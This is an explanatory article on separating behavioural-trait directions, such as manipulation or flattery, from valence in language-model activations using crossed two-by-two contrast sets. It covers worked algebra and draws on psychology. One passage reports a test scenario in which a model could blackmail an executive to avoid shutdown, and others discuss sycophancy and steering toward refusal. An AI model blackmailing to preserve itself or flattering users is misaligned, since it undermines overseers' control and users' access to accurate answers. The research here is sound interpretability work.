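# Crossing behavioral traits with good and bad valence in two-by-two minimal-pair sets

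## Why a direction for a trait can turn out to measure good versus bad

A large language model, a neural network that predicts text, turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. Researchers search those numbers for patterns that go with a behavioral trait such as manipulation, honesty or flattery. A pattern that really represented manipulation could be used to detect manipulative text, or to make a model's own writing more or less manipulative. To find such a pattern, researchers compare texts that show the trait with texts that lack it, but these texts usually differ in valence too. Valence is how good or bad something is in tone (how warm or cold the wording sounds), in the moral judgment a reader would make, or in how things turn out. A two-by-two minimal-pair set separates trait from valence by using closely matched texts of both good and bad valence, with and without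 the trait.

An ordinary contrast set for manipulation might pair a speaker who tells a partner, "Go on, leave. Nobody else would put up with you," with one who says, "I'd miss you, but it's your decision, and I'll answer anything you ask." The first speaker is manipulative and cold, while the second is warm and not manipulative. Most readers would condemn the first and approve of the second. If a hundred pairs all differ in these ways, the set can't show whether a direction derived from it measures manipulation or valence.

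### Finding and using a direction

The lists of numbers are the model's activations. At each layer, one of the stacked processing steps in the network, every piece of text has an activation vector; in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it has 3,584 entries. A direction is a vector in the same space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest recipe for one is the difference in means:

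v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

For matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within pairs, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes. Any consistent difference within the pairs, intended or not, therefore ends up in v.

In a toy model, each activation consists of two numbers, the first of which increases with manipulation and the second with warmth of tone. Real activations don't come with such labels, which is what makes the problem hard. If the hostile manipulators average (4, 1) and the kind truth-tellers average (1, 5), the difference between the averages is v = (3, −4).

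Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. The toy v has a cosine of 0.6 with pure manipulation, (1, 0), and 0.8 with pure coldness, (0, −1), so it lies closer to coldness than to manipulation, the trait it is supposed to capture.

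Probing means estimating a property from the activations, here by taking the dot product of a new text's activation with v. A warm manipulator at (4, 5) scores −8 and a blunt truth-teller at (1, 1) scores −1, so the probe ranks the truth-teller as more manipulative.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h while the model writes, giving h′ = h + βv, where β sets the strength. With β = 0.5, the kind truth-teller moves from (1, 5) to (2.5, 3), becoming somewhat more manipulative and a good deal colder. Someone who saw the output turn nasty could easily mistake this for successful steering.

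*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two directions entangled when their cosine is not zero, so that a push along one also moves the other. Some entanglement may belong to the concepts themselves, since toxic text usually does have negative sentiment. The rest comes from the examples used to build the directions. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task in which models judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradiction items, the models almost always output "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed, so a vector built from successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one label. A vector extracted with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, failed in the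 same way, and accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2%.

### How much of the activation space valence takes up

A valence confound matters because valence has a large effect on activations in most of the models that researchers have examined. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the components that dominate emotionally neutral text. The first principal component of the resulting 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, it correlated at 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant people rate the emotion. A second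 component explained 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of the emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this and expected that even a simple model of word meanings might show something similar. Results in Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) supported that expectation. In six open Gemma 2 models, with 205,200 stories, the first component explained 26.7% to 31.9% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. Three of the six were base models, which lack the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the axis cannot come from that training. Vectors built only from the models' stored word representations, before any layer had run, correlated with valence at about 0.5, so word choice alone brings a good deal of valence into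 a contrast set.

Context also adds valence. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user whose marriage had been going "really good" with one whose marriage had been "really hard", and gave both the same next sentence about an anniversary party. The late layers still showed a difference in emotion on the identical words, so neutral wording in a hostile scene may not have neutral activations.

The valence axis varies more across models and layers than these correlations suggest. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two other open models. Gemma's correlation peaked in the earlier layers and then largely disappeared, while Apertus showed almost none until halfway through the network. The direction also changed from layer to layer and depended on which model had written the stories. *A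 Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a strong axis in seven of 14 models and no detectable axis in three older, small ones. Even where the axis is strong, other directions also carry sentiment. Subtracting one ready-made valence vector is therefore a risky way to repair a confounded trait direction.

Trait directions show a pattern similar to that of emotion words, where it might be expected because pleasantness is close to what those words mean. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) computed 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as the difference in means between responses written for the two ends of a scale such as joyful–miserable. The two dominant axes among these directions matched social warmth and intellectual competence. Psychologists in the 1960s found the same pair in people's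 impressions of one another and called them the social good–bad axis and the intellectual good–bad axis. A trait direction can therefore lean toward "good" in more than one sense. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests another. In three models, the main axis among traits ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive, or in Llama from agreeable to antagonistic, and it also seemed to separate traits that people expect of an AI assistant from traits they would discourage.

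None of this implies that a model feels anything. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current experiments do not distinguish states that function like pleasure or pain from related things such as value judgments or attributing feelings to someone else. The distinction hardly matters for a contrast set, because an axis that only sorts descriptions of feelings can still contaminate a trait direction.

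### Goodness, truth and saying yes

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) argues that a single dimension, which it names the Valence-Assent Axis, encodes both what is good and what is true. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer A for support or B for opposition to 175 statements of value, such as one holding that abortion should be legal. At layer 28 of 48, the first principal component of the activations explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. They then derived a valence axis from a task in which the model labeled single words positive or negative, and a truth axis from questions about alphabetical order. Scores on the first component correlated at 0.964 with those on the valence axis and at 0.995 with those on the truth axis.

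Those two figures compare how the axes rank the same items. The axes are less similar as vectors, with correlations of only 0.556 and 0.640. Two directions at a wide angle can still rank a set of items almost identically if the items vary mainly along a component that both directions share.

They could have only approval in common. The approving answer was "support" in the first task, "positive" in the second and "right" in the third, so it was always at the good or true end. Lu and colleagues varied the answer letters, using M and N in a related task on news headlines, which rules out a simple bias toward the letter A. But no task required the model to say yes to something bad, such as by asking whether "loss" is a negative word. The results for smaller models also point toward this explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the axis predicted the model's own answers to the alphabet questions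 almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the correct answers much less well (0.719).

One of the study's experiments is evidence that the axis measures valence itself. The prompt was a string of X's followed by two words to choose between, with no statement to agree or disagree with. Steering along the axis strongly shifted the choice when one word was good and the other bad, but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana". However, some of the good-bad pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", can also express agreement or disagreement. The study therefore gives good evidence for a dominant evaluative signal and weaker evidence that the signal is valence rather than agreement. A direction meant to measure flattery could pick up either one, because flatterers are pleasant and also tend to agree.

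Research on truth directions shows how to separate confounded properties. Researchers can make "true" and "affirmative" vary independently by using both affirmative and negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, a direction that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, while a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence explained about 0.1. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more of the variance than the first.

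### Valence can produce the behavior too

Making a model flatter users more by adding a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents flattery, though researchers often defend trait directions this way. Adding an emotion direction sometimes has the same effect. Sofroniew and colleagues increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, by adding their vectors for happy, loving or calm. Subtracting those vectors reduced sycophancy and made the answers harsher.

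Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1-8B along separate axes for valence and arousal, which they had fitted to emotion vectors from a large collection of labeled texts. Steering toward negative valence raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, from 8% to 55%, and steering equally far toward positive valence lowered it to 2%. Steering toward negative valence also cut sycophancy on a set of political questions from 78% to 47%. Random directions had almost no effect. They attribute part of the effect to vocabulary, because words that begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie on the negative-valence, low-arousal side of the space, while words that begin a compliant answer lie nearer the positive-valence side.

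Steering along valence had less consistent effects than steering along arousal, though. Arousal steering changed refusal steadily in both directions on all three refusal benchmarks, while steering toward either end of the valence axis lowered sycophancy on one benchmark. Valence also doesn't explain every behavior. In a test scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, adding either the happy vector or the sad vector made blackmail rarer. A steering result for a trait direction should therefore be compared with steering along valence, and preferably along arousal as well.

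### Overlap that is not valence

Not everything that trait directions have in common is valence. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, training each copy further on examples of a single trait. They then measured the shift in average activation at layer 31 between the original model and each copy on 50 neutral prompts. The cosines between these shifts were positive for all 276 pairs of copies, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

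The directions for benevolent and malevolent traits did not point in opposite ways, which is evidence that valence did not dominate them. Much of their overlap was a drift common to all the copies, which made up 52% of the length of a typical direction and apparently came from fine-tuning itself. After Hunter and colleagues removed this drift, traits that looked like opposites in the models' behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs were.

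The result does not carry over directly to contrast sets. Hunter and colleagues compared different networks on the same prompts, whereas a difference in means usually compares different texts in one network, where no fine-tuning drift can arise. But directions from contrast sets may share other components, such as text length, formatting or the answer label. A high cosine between a manipulation direction and a cruelty direction therefore shows that they share something, but a further test is needed to tell whether it is valence.

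The direct remedy is to vary trait and valence independently in the texts. For manipulation and tone, each scenario has four versions: a hostile manipulator, a warm manipulator, a blunt truth-teller and a kind truth-teller. Each side of the difference in means then has as many warm texts as cold ones, so the average effect of tone cancels, provided that the warm manipulator is as warm as the kind truth-teller. The same four texts can also test an existing direction. A direction that tracks manipulation should score the warm manipulator above the blunt truth-teller, while one that tracks coldness will score the blunt truth-teller higher.

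## Choosing the trait and the kind of valence to cross

Crossing a trait with valence means including every combination of the two, but a two-by-two set balances only the kind of valence its writers chose. The set described above, with two manipulators and two truth-tellers, balances tone, but most readers will still judge both manipulators morally worse than either truth-teller. A direction computed from this set may therefore separate bad conduct from good rather than manipulation from its absence.

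### Four kinds of valence

Four kinds of valence matter when a text shows one person speaking to another: tone, moral judgment, the pleasantness of the events in the text, and the benefit or harm to the listener. The last two are both kinds of outcome. A text can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, a doctor who gently explains a serious diagnosis speaks warmly, does something most readers approve of, and helps the patient, but the diagnosis itself is unpleasant.

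Psychologists who study emotion make similar distinctions. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, describe five ways people evaluate an event: how pleasant it is, whether it serves their goals, how much power they have over it, whether it fits their self-image, and whether it is morally good. These evaluations can conflict, as when a dieter enjoys sugary food. Shuman and colleagues propose that people also combine them into one overall value when choosing between options. If language models have learned a similar overall value, moral badness left in a set could bring back the good–bad axis that crossing tone was meant to remove.

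Some evidence suggests that kinds of valence are also distinct in language models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) had 50 models answer 45 psychological questionnaires and found one component that explained 47.1% of the variance in their scores. Three raters then scored questionnaire items on six properties, including valence and social desirability. Across 289 items, how an item related to the component correlated at −0.316 with valence and −0.385 with social desirability. In a regression on all six properties, social desirability kept a clear association with the component, but valence did not. The study concerns the models' answers rather than their activations, and the effects of two overlapping ratings are hard to separate, but the result is a reason not to use a single positive–negative rating for every kind of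 valence.

### What crossing tone leaves behind

Warm manipulation is common enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with ten tactics a man might use to get a woman to do what he wants. The first is charming her, and others include making her feel guilty, nagging her, and making her doubt her own judgment. He could use most of these in either a warm or a cold tone.

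Moral judgment is much harder to vary, because calling something manipulation is usually already a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates which influences are manipulative from when manipulation is wrong. The trait definition for a contrast set should cover only what counts as manipulation, because if it includes wrongness, no text can show manipulation that isn't wrong.

Even with a neutral definition, readers may disagree about whether an admirable case is manipulation at all. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who uses this effect to steer a patient toward the better choice is manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral.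 Readers who approve of the aim may therefore not count the act as manipulation, which would leave the set without a usable example of good manipulation.

Deception is a better trait for crossing with moral judgment. Someone who says "I'm working late on Saturday" may be hiding a surprise party or an affair, and most readers will approve of the lie in the first case and condemn it in the second. Truthful speech can also be good or bad, since a speaker may be admitting a mistake or revealing a secret that a friend asked them to keep. These items vary the speaker's purpose and can leave the wording almost unchanged, whereas items that cross tone vary the wording and keep the purpose the same.

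The surprise party lie also benefits the person who hears it, so approval and benefit go together. But when someone lies to a burglar about where the jewelry is, readers approve even though the lie leaves the burglar worse off. A set that crosses a trait with moral judgment should either include both kinds of case or keep the effect on the listener constant.

The table below lists which versions of five traits seem possible in ordinary usage. "Both" means the trait can occur with good and bad valence of that kind. The entries are judgments, and raters may well disagree with some of them.

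| Trait | Tone | Events described | Moral judgment | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Both | Both | Bad; good versions are disputed | Both |
| Deception | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Honesty | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Flattery | Warm or neutral; cold is doubtful | Both | Mostly mild disapproval; good versions exist, such as encouraging a nervous performer | Both |
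| Cruelty | Both | Unpleasant only | Bad only | Harmful only, if the listener is the target |

A full design also needs texts without the trait at both levels of valence, and these can introduce a confound. If the texts without flattery criticize the listener, the set compares praise with criticism. Sincere, accurate praise is a better comparison because the listener then hears something pleasant in every version.

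### Peabody's sets of trait words

The psychologist Dean Peabody introduced a design of this kind in 1967, for single words. Most words for personality both describe people and evaluate them. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, explain that Peabody chose sets of four adjectives in which the two aspects vary separately:

| | Favorable | Unfavorable |
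|---|---|---|
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends freely | generous | extravagant |

Cautious, timid, bold and rash form another set. An ordinary personality scale would run from cautious to rash or from bold to timid, and either one mixes a difference in behavior with a difference in approval.

Two mixed scales are enough to recover both aspects. Suppose a rater gives someone +2 on a scale from extravagant (−3) to thrifty (+3) and −1 on a scale from stingy (−3) to generous (+3). The person seems fairly thrifty and slightly stingy. The average of the scores, 0.5, measures how favorable the impression is. Half their difference, 1.5, measures how tight with money the person seems.

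In *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, Tremmel and Wahl (2023) used 32 of Peabody's adjective pairs to measure indirectly what 194 people thought of leaders. The scores from these pairs often favored female leaders over male ones. But when participants wrote down their own associations and marked each as positive or negative, the women judged their associations with female leaders more negatively than those with male leaders.

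Saucier and colleagues describe two other ways to control for evaluation. Researchers can collect ratings of how desirable each word is and remove their effect statistically, or they can use only words that are close to neutral. Similarly, researchers who build trait directions can subtract a valence direction or write bland texts. Bland texts may well give a cleaner direction, but they cannot show how that direction behaves when the wording is very warm or very cold. A crossed set can show this because its texts, like the words Peabody deliberately chose, are not neutral.

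One objection to removing evaluation at all, which Saucier and colleagues take seriously, is that desirability carries real information about people and ratings tend to predict less well without it. Likewise, if a manipulation detector will only be used on hostile manipulators, coldness is useful evidence and there is little reason to discard it. Crossing matters when the detector also has to catch polite manipulators, or when researchers want to know what the direction represents.

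Peabody argued that people do not judge personality mostly by sorting others into good and bad. In *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception*, Peabody (1970) reviewed the evidence, including other psychologists' studies, and concluded that across many traits, evaluation and description were about equally important in determining which traits go together. Description mattered more when people judged separate traits with a strong descriptive link, and also when they combined several traits. A reader who learns that someone is cautious may therefore infer "timid" because the behavior is similar, or "bold" because both traits are approved of, and neither kind of inference is always stronger.

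### Why "cruel" is harder to cross than "frank"

Peabody's 1967 study covered only trait adjectives whose descriptive and evaluative parts he could separate. He returned to some of the omitted words, those for achievement and affiliation, in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). Ten undergraduates judged what each of 120 traits implied on 55 scales. The resulting factors mixed description with evaluation, but Peabody could separate the two statistically by rotating the factors into one evaluative dimension and several descriptive ones, even where the vocabulary had no matching set of four words.

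*Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989) helps explain some of these gaps. Peabody and Goldberg grouped 40 common trait scales into six families. Assertiveness had a conceptual opposite in unassertiveness, and impulse expression had one in impulse control. In these families, each way of behaving has both favorable and unfavorable words. Affiliation, which includes warm–cold and friendly–unfriendly, had no such opposite, and neither did conscientiousness. Their unfavorable ends could be labeled only "nonaffiliation" and "nonconscientiousness".

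The scales frank–secretive and discreet–indiscreet together make a set like Peabody's, because frank and indiscreet people both speak openly while discreet and secretive people both hold back. Peabody and Goldberg plotted each word's descriptive meaning on a circle, leaving out evaluation. Frank falls at 155 degrees and indiscreet at 130, with secretive and discreet on the other side at 335 and 310. These positions are approximate, since frank–secretive was one of three scales that gave inconsistent results across their data.

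Unkindness has no comparable partner. Cold, harsh, unkind and selfish all lie between 17 and 67 degrees on the circle. The nearest favorable words on either side are hard-working, at 17 degrees, and persistent, at 67, and neither names a good way of being unkind. "Cruel" is not among the scales, but it would probably lie in the same range.

*Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) includes "cruel" among the thick concepts, which combine evaluation with substantial description. "Bad" is thin because it condemns an act while describing very little. Vayrynen points out that an act counts as "selfish", another thick concept, only if it puts the agent's own interests ahead of other people's to some degree. Cruelty similarly seems to require both suffering and something to condemn. A physiotherapist who hurts a patient while loosening a frozen shoulder causes pain on purpose, but few people would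 call the treatment cruel.

Researchers can avoid this problem by crossing only the descriptive part of the trait with valence. Readers approve of some forms of deliberately causing pain and condemn others, so examples can be written for all four combinations of trait and valence. The resulting direction would represent causing pain, and calling it a cruelty direction would be misleading. Peabody's selection also suggests some caution about generalizing, because the traits that cross easily are those with a strong descriptive meaning apart from their valence. Success with frankness is therefore weak evidence about traits like cruelty.

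### Why natural text has few warm manipulators

It may be hard to collect all four cells from existing text instead of writing them, because people seem to rarely describe others as untrustworthy but friendly, or as trustworthy but unfriendly. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) collected ratings of 1,633 combinations of a sentence and a person or group it mentions. Four to seven raters scored how trustworthy, sociable and competent each sentence made the person or group seem, with a separate score from −3 to +3 for each trait.

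Trust and sociability correlated at 0.79, and very few sentences scored positive on one and negative on the other. Mostly different people rated the two properties, so the correlation does not come from individuals repeating their own answers. When Ayesh and colleagues randomly split the raters for a single property, the two halves correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability. Trust ratings therefore predicted sociability ratings about as well as one half of the sociability raters predicted the other, although having fewer raters in each half lowers the correlation between halves. Competence was easier to separate from both, correlating at 0.67 with trust and 0.68 with sociability. Some writers called a politician dishonest and hateful but still implied that the politician was capable.

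The figure of 0.79 may be too high for other kinds of text. About nine-tenths of the sentences came from social media posts about divisive subjects such as Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and abortion, and people who oppose a politician tend to call them both dishonest and unpleasant. The raters also judged the person described, whereas tone concerns how the speaker sounds. Novels or workplace emails might well contain more polite manipulators. But a random sample of ordinary text would probably still fill the cells very unevenly, and the few examples in the rare cells would differ from the rest in topic, length and much else, so matched texts in equal numbers have to be written for the purpose.

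### When an edit of tone changes the apparent intent

Changing only the tone of a message can change the speaker's apparent intent, and with it how manipulative the speaker seems. A request to stay home from a job interview may sound controlling if it is curt but concerned if it is warm, though some readers will find the warm version more calculating.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in surveys. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider experiments in which people read different versions of a scenario. The versions are information equivalent if the change between them leaves readers' beliefs about the background as they were. For warm and cold versions of a message, the condition is:

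B(warm) = B(cold), for every reader

Here B stands for a reader's beliefs about background features of the scene, such as what the speaker wanted before speaking. Randomly assigning the versions does not make the condition true, because readers draw on what usually goes together in the world.

In the main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The two groups formed different beliefs about all ten background features that Dafoe and colleagues asked about. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think the country was richer, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Questions like these, about things the edit should not affect, are called placebo tests.

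Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about any specific country did not help. Stating details such as the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but left large differences in beliefs about region, religion and oil reserves. For a contrast set, the equivalent is to state the speaker's motive identically in all four versions. This should help with the motive, but may do little for other inferences, such as how long the two people have known each other or who has more power. Adding too many details also makes the scene implausible.

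The most effective remedy was to make the difference between versions an accident within the story. In one scenario, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survived and the country stayed democratic, or he died and the army took over. Respondents' beliefs about most background features then differed much less between versions. Another experiment described a dispute between China and the United States. Respondents who read that China had shot down an American plane differed from those who did not in how hostile they thought China's intentions were. That difference disappeared when the two versions instead described planes colliding or narrowly missing each other.

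A writer could similarly make tone accidental by having the speaker dictate a message to one of two assistants, one who writes warmly and one who writes curtly, and never see the result. But readers might then credit the warmth to the assistant, and the set would no longer contain a warm manipulator. Dafoe and colleagues warn more generally that describing the accident can change the thing under study. For most sets, stating a motive and checking what readers infer about intent is probably the better compromise.

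The condition covers only background features, which the edited feature would not affect in reality, so some changes in a reader's beliefs are not faults. For example, a cold message may hurt the listener, and a reader who infers the hurt has understood the text. The speaker's reason for sending the message should stay the same, because it came before the wording.

A language model may draw similar inferences as it processes a text. In Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of the two marriages, earlier context changed the activations on identical later words. This suggests that neutral wording after the edit won't remove these inferences.

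### Writing the specification

These decisions belong in a specification written before any of the texts. Manipulation needs particular care because philosophers don't agree on how to define it. Some accounts define it as hidden influence, which fits deception and undermining someone's confidence but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a more modest proposal by the philosopher Alan Strudler, that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. This leaves open whether other influences are manipulative too, but it is enough for a contrast set, which needs clear cases and doesn't have to cover every form of the trait.

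A specification for crossing manipulation with tone might read as follows:

- Trait: the speaker tries to change the listener's decision by a means that would fail if the listener understood it. In the versions without the trait, the speaker wants the same decision and gives accurate reasons for it openly. The definition mentions neither wrongness nor harm.
- Valence: tone only, meaning how warm or cold the speaker's wording sounds toward the listener. The warm versions must be equally warm with and without manipulation, and the cold versions equally cold.
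- Fixed within each scenario: who the two people are, how well they know each other, the decision at stake, what the speaker wants and why, the true facts, what the listener finally does, and the approximate length and format of the text.
- Not crossed: moral judgment. Readers will probably disapprove more of the manipulative versions, so the researchers should measure that difference and should not describe the resulting direction as free of valence.

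## What a two-by-two set separates, in numbers

A set that crosses manipulation with tone yields four average activations, one for each cell. How researchers combine these averages determines how much of the resulting direction reflects manipulation and how much reflects tone.

### The cell-mean model

Let t be +1 for manipulative texts and −1 for texts without manipulation, and let v be +1 for warm texts and −1 for cold ones. (From here on, v is a level of valence, and d is a direction.) The average activation in any cell is then

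μ(t, v) = m + t·a + v·b + t·v·c

Here m, a, b and c are vectors with as many entries as an activation:

- m is the average of the four cells. It holds whatever all the texts share, such as their language and format.
- a is half the main effect of the trait. Averaged over the two tones, manipulation changes the activation by 2a.
- b is half the main effect of tone. Averaged over texts with and without manipulation, going from cold to warm changes the activation by 2b.
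- c is the interaction. Manipulation changes the activation by 2a + 2c in warm texts and by 2a − 2c in cold ones.

| | Warm (v = +1) | Cold (v = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (t = +1) | m + a + b + c | m + a − b − c |
| Not manipulative (t = −1) | m − a + b − c | m − a − b + c |

Writing the averages this way requires no assumptions about the network, because four vectors can always reproduce four averages exactly. For example, the toy activations from earlier give m = (2.5, 3), a = (1.5, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (0, 0).

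### The usual contrast and the balanced one

An ordinary contrast set has only hostile manipulators and kind truth-tellers, so its difference in means is

d(usual) = (m + a − b − c) − (m − a + b − c) = 2a − 2b

The shared part and the interaction cancel, but tone does not. Adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate of 2a − 2b more precise but does not separate a from b. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes the same limit in a study of small language models trained with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five design choices. Repeating the runs could not separate effects that the chosen combinations mixed together, and a small measured effect could be two large effects of opposite sign that nearly cancelled.

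With all four cells, researchers can subtract the average of the two truth-teller cells from the average of the two manipulator cells:

d(trait) = ½[(m + a + b + c) + (m + a − b − c)] − ½[(m − a + b − c) + (m − a − b + c)] = 2a

Both b and c drop out. Averaging the other way, warm cells minus cold cells, gives the tone direction 2b from the same texts.

Balancing an unwanted factor in this way has worked on real models. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines steering directions taken from questions with coded answers, where a direction can pick up the code as well as the behavior. The study averaged directions from six codes. Under the code that had produced the ordinary direction, the ordinary direction had an effect of 4.624 and the averaged direction had an effect of 1.255, but the averaged direction had a larger effect when the model completed the label directly. Much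 of the ordinary direction's apparent strength therefore depended on the code. The test used the same six codes as the average, so it doesn't show what would happen with a seventh.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a has length 1, b has length 2, the two are orthogonal (at right angles), and c is zero. Suppose also that each cell's valence exactly matches its label and that each cell has enough texts to make sampling error negligible.

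The usual direction, 2a − 2b, has length √(4 + 16) = 4.47. Its cosine with the true trait direction is 2/4.47 = 0.45, and its cosine with coldness is 0.89.

Now take a second trait, such as boastfulness, and suppose that its own vector a₂ also has length 1 and is orthogonal to both a and b. If researchers build its contrast set in the same way, with nasty boasters and pleasant modest people, the two directions have the dot product

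(2a − 2b)·(2a₂ − 2b) = 4|b|² = 16

Each direction has a squared length of 20, so their cosine is 16/20 = 0.80. Two traits with nothing in common would look closely related because both sets contain the same difference in tone.

Crossing the set brings this cosine to zero only if the valence really balances. Suppose raters score warmth from −1 to +1 and the manipulative texts average −0.2 while the others average +0.2. The gap of 0.4 is a fifth of the full range, and the trait contrast becomes 2a − 0.4b. If both traits have this flaw, their cosine falls to 0.14 instead of zero. More generally, if the gap is a share s of the full range and b is r times as long as a:

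cosine with the true trait = 1/√(1 + s²r²)

cosine between two unrelated traits = s²r²/(1 + s²r²)

| Valence gap, as a share of the full range | Direction | Cosine with the true trait | Cosine between two unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual contrast) | 2a − 2b | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2a − b | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2a − 0.4b | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 2a | 1 | 0 |

Because s and r enter only as a product, the same gap distorts the estimated trait direction more where valence is strong. If b were five times as long as a, a gap of a fifth would give the estimate a cosine of 0.71 with the true trait, and estimates for two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.50 with each other. When researchers check the texts with raters, they should therefore set a stricter tolerance for imbalance if valence strongly affects the layer they plan to use.

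The formulas also assume that activations change in proportion to warmth, so a text halfway between cold and warm has an activation halfway between those of the cold and warm texts.

### Unequal cell counts

A set can contain all four kinds of text and still be confounded if some kinds are much more common than others. Suppose there are 100 cold and 20 warm manipulative texts, and 20 cold and 100 warm texts without manipulation. Pooling all 120 manipulative texts gives an average v of (20 − 100)/120 = −2/3, and pooling the other 120 gives +2/3. The difference in means is

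d(pooled) = 2a − (4/3)b

With the lengths from the worked example, its cosine with the true trait is 0.60. If researchers instead average the texts within each cell and then weight the cells equally, they recover 2a.

In *Unequal Sample Sizes*, Lane works through the same problem with invented data on cholesterol. Four of the five people on a low-fat diet exercised, compared with one of the five on a high-fat diet. In the pooled averages, the low-fat diet appears to have lowered cholesterol by 22 points more than the high-fat diet, but weighting the cell averages equally reduces the difference to 15.6 points. The other 6.4 points came from exercise.

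Equal weighting increases random error, because the 20 texts in a small cell count for as much as the 100 in a large one. If texts vary equally within every cell, the random error in 2a is about a third larger than it would be with 60 texts per cell. Weighting also can't correct for differences in subject matter. The 20 warm manipulators may come from different scenarios than the 100 cold ones, so that their averages reflect topic as well as tone. Using only item families that have all four versions avoids both problems, since the counts are then equal and every cell covers the same scenarios.

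But dropping incomplete families is not always safe. Lane warns that no adjustment works when the treatment causes the losses, as when people quit an experiment because the task embarrasses them. Similarly, if warm manipulation is hard to write about money but easy to write about friendship, the complete families will mostly concern friendship. The contrast within those families is still balanced, but it may not hold for money.

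Pooling is sometimes legitimate. Lane notes that weighting by cell size makes sense when the sizes reflect the population of interest. Pooling can therefore be reasonable for a detector meant for text in which most manipulators are hostile, but the detector's direction then represents manipulation as it usually occurs, including coldness.

### Unequal counts in a real model

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used the same cell-mean model for a different pair of properties. Lu, who also co-wrote the Valence-Assent Axis study, crossed whether a model's answer was correct with whether the model later endorsed it as correct. The questions were about mathematics and film casts, and each contributed one correct and one wrong answer. The four models had up to 14 billion parameters.

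This pairing did not balance endorsement. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct endorsed 2,139 of its correct answers and rejected 168, while it endorsed 1,719 of its wrong answers and rejected 588. In general, if the average v is p among texts with the trait and q among those without it, then

d(pooled) = 2a + (p − q)b + (p + q)c

For these counts, where t is correctness and v is endorsement, p is 0.85 and q is 0.49, which gives 2a + 0.36b + 1.34c. Most of the contamination could therefore come from the interaction, c. In the example with 100 and 20 texts, c canceled despite the unequal counts because p and q were equal in size and opposite in sign.

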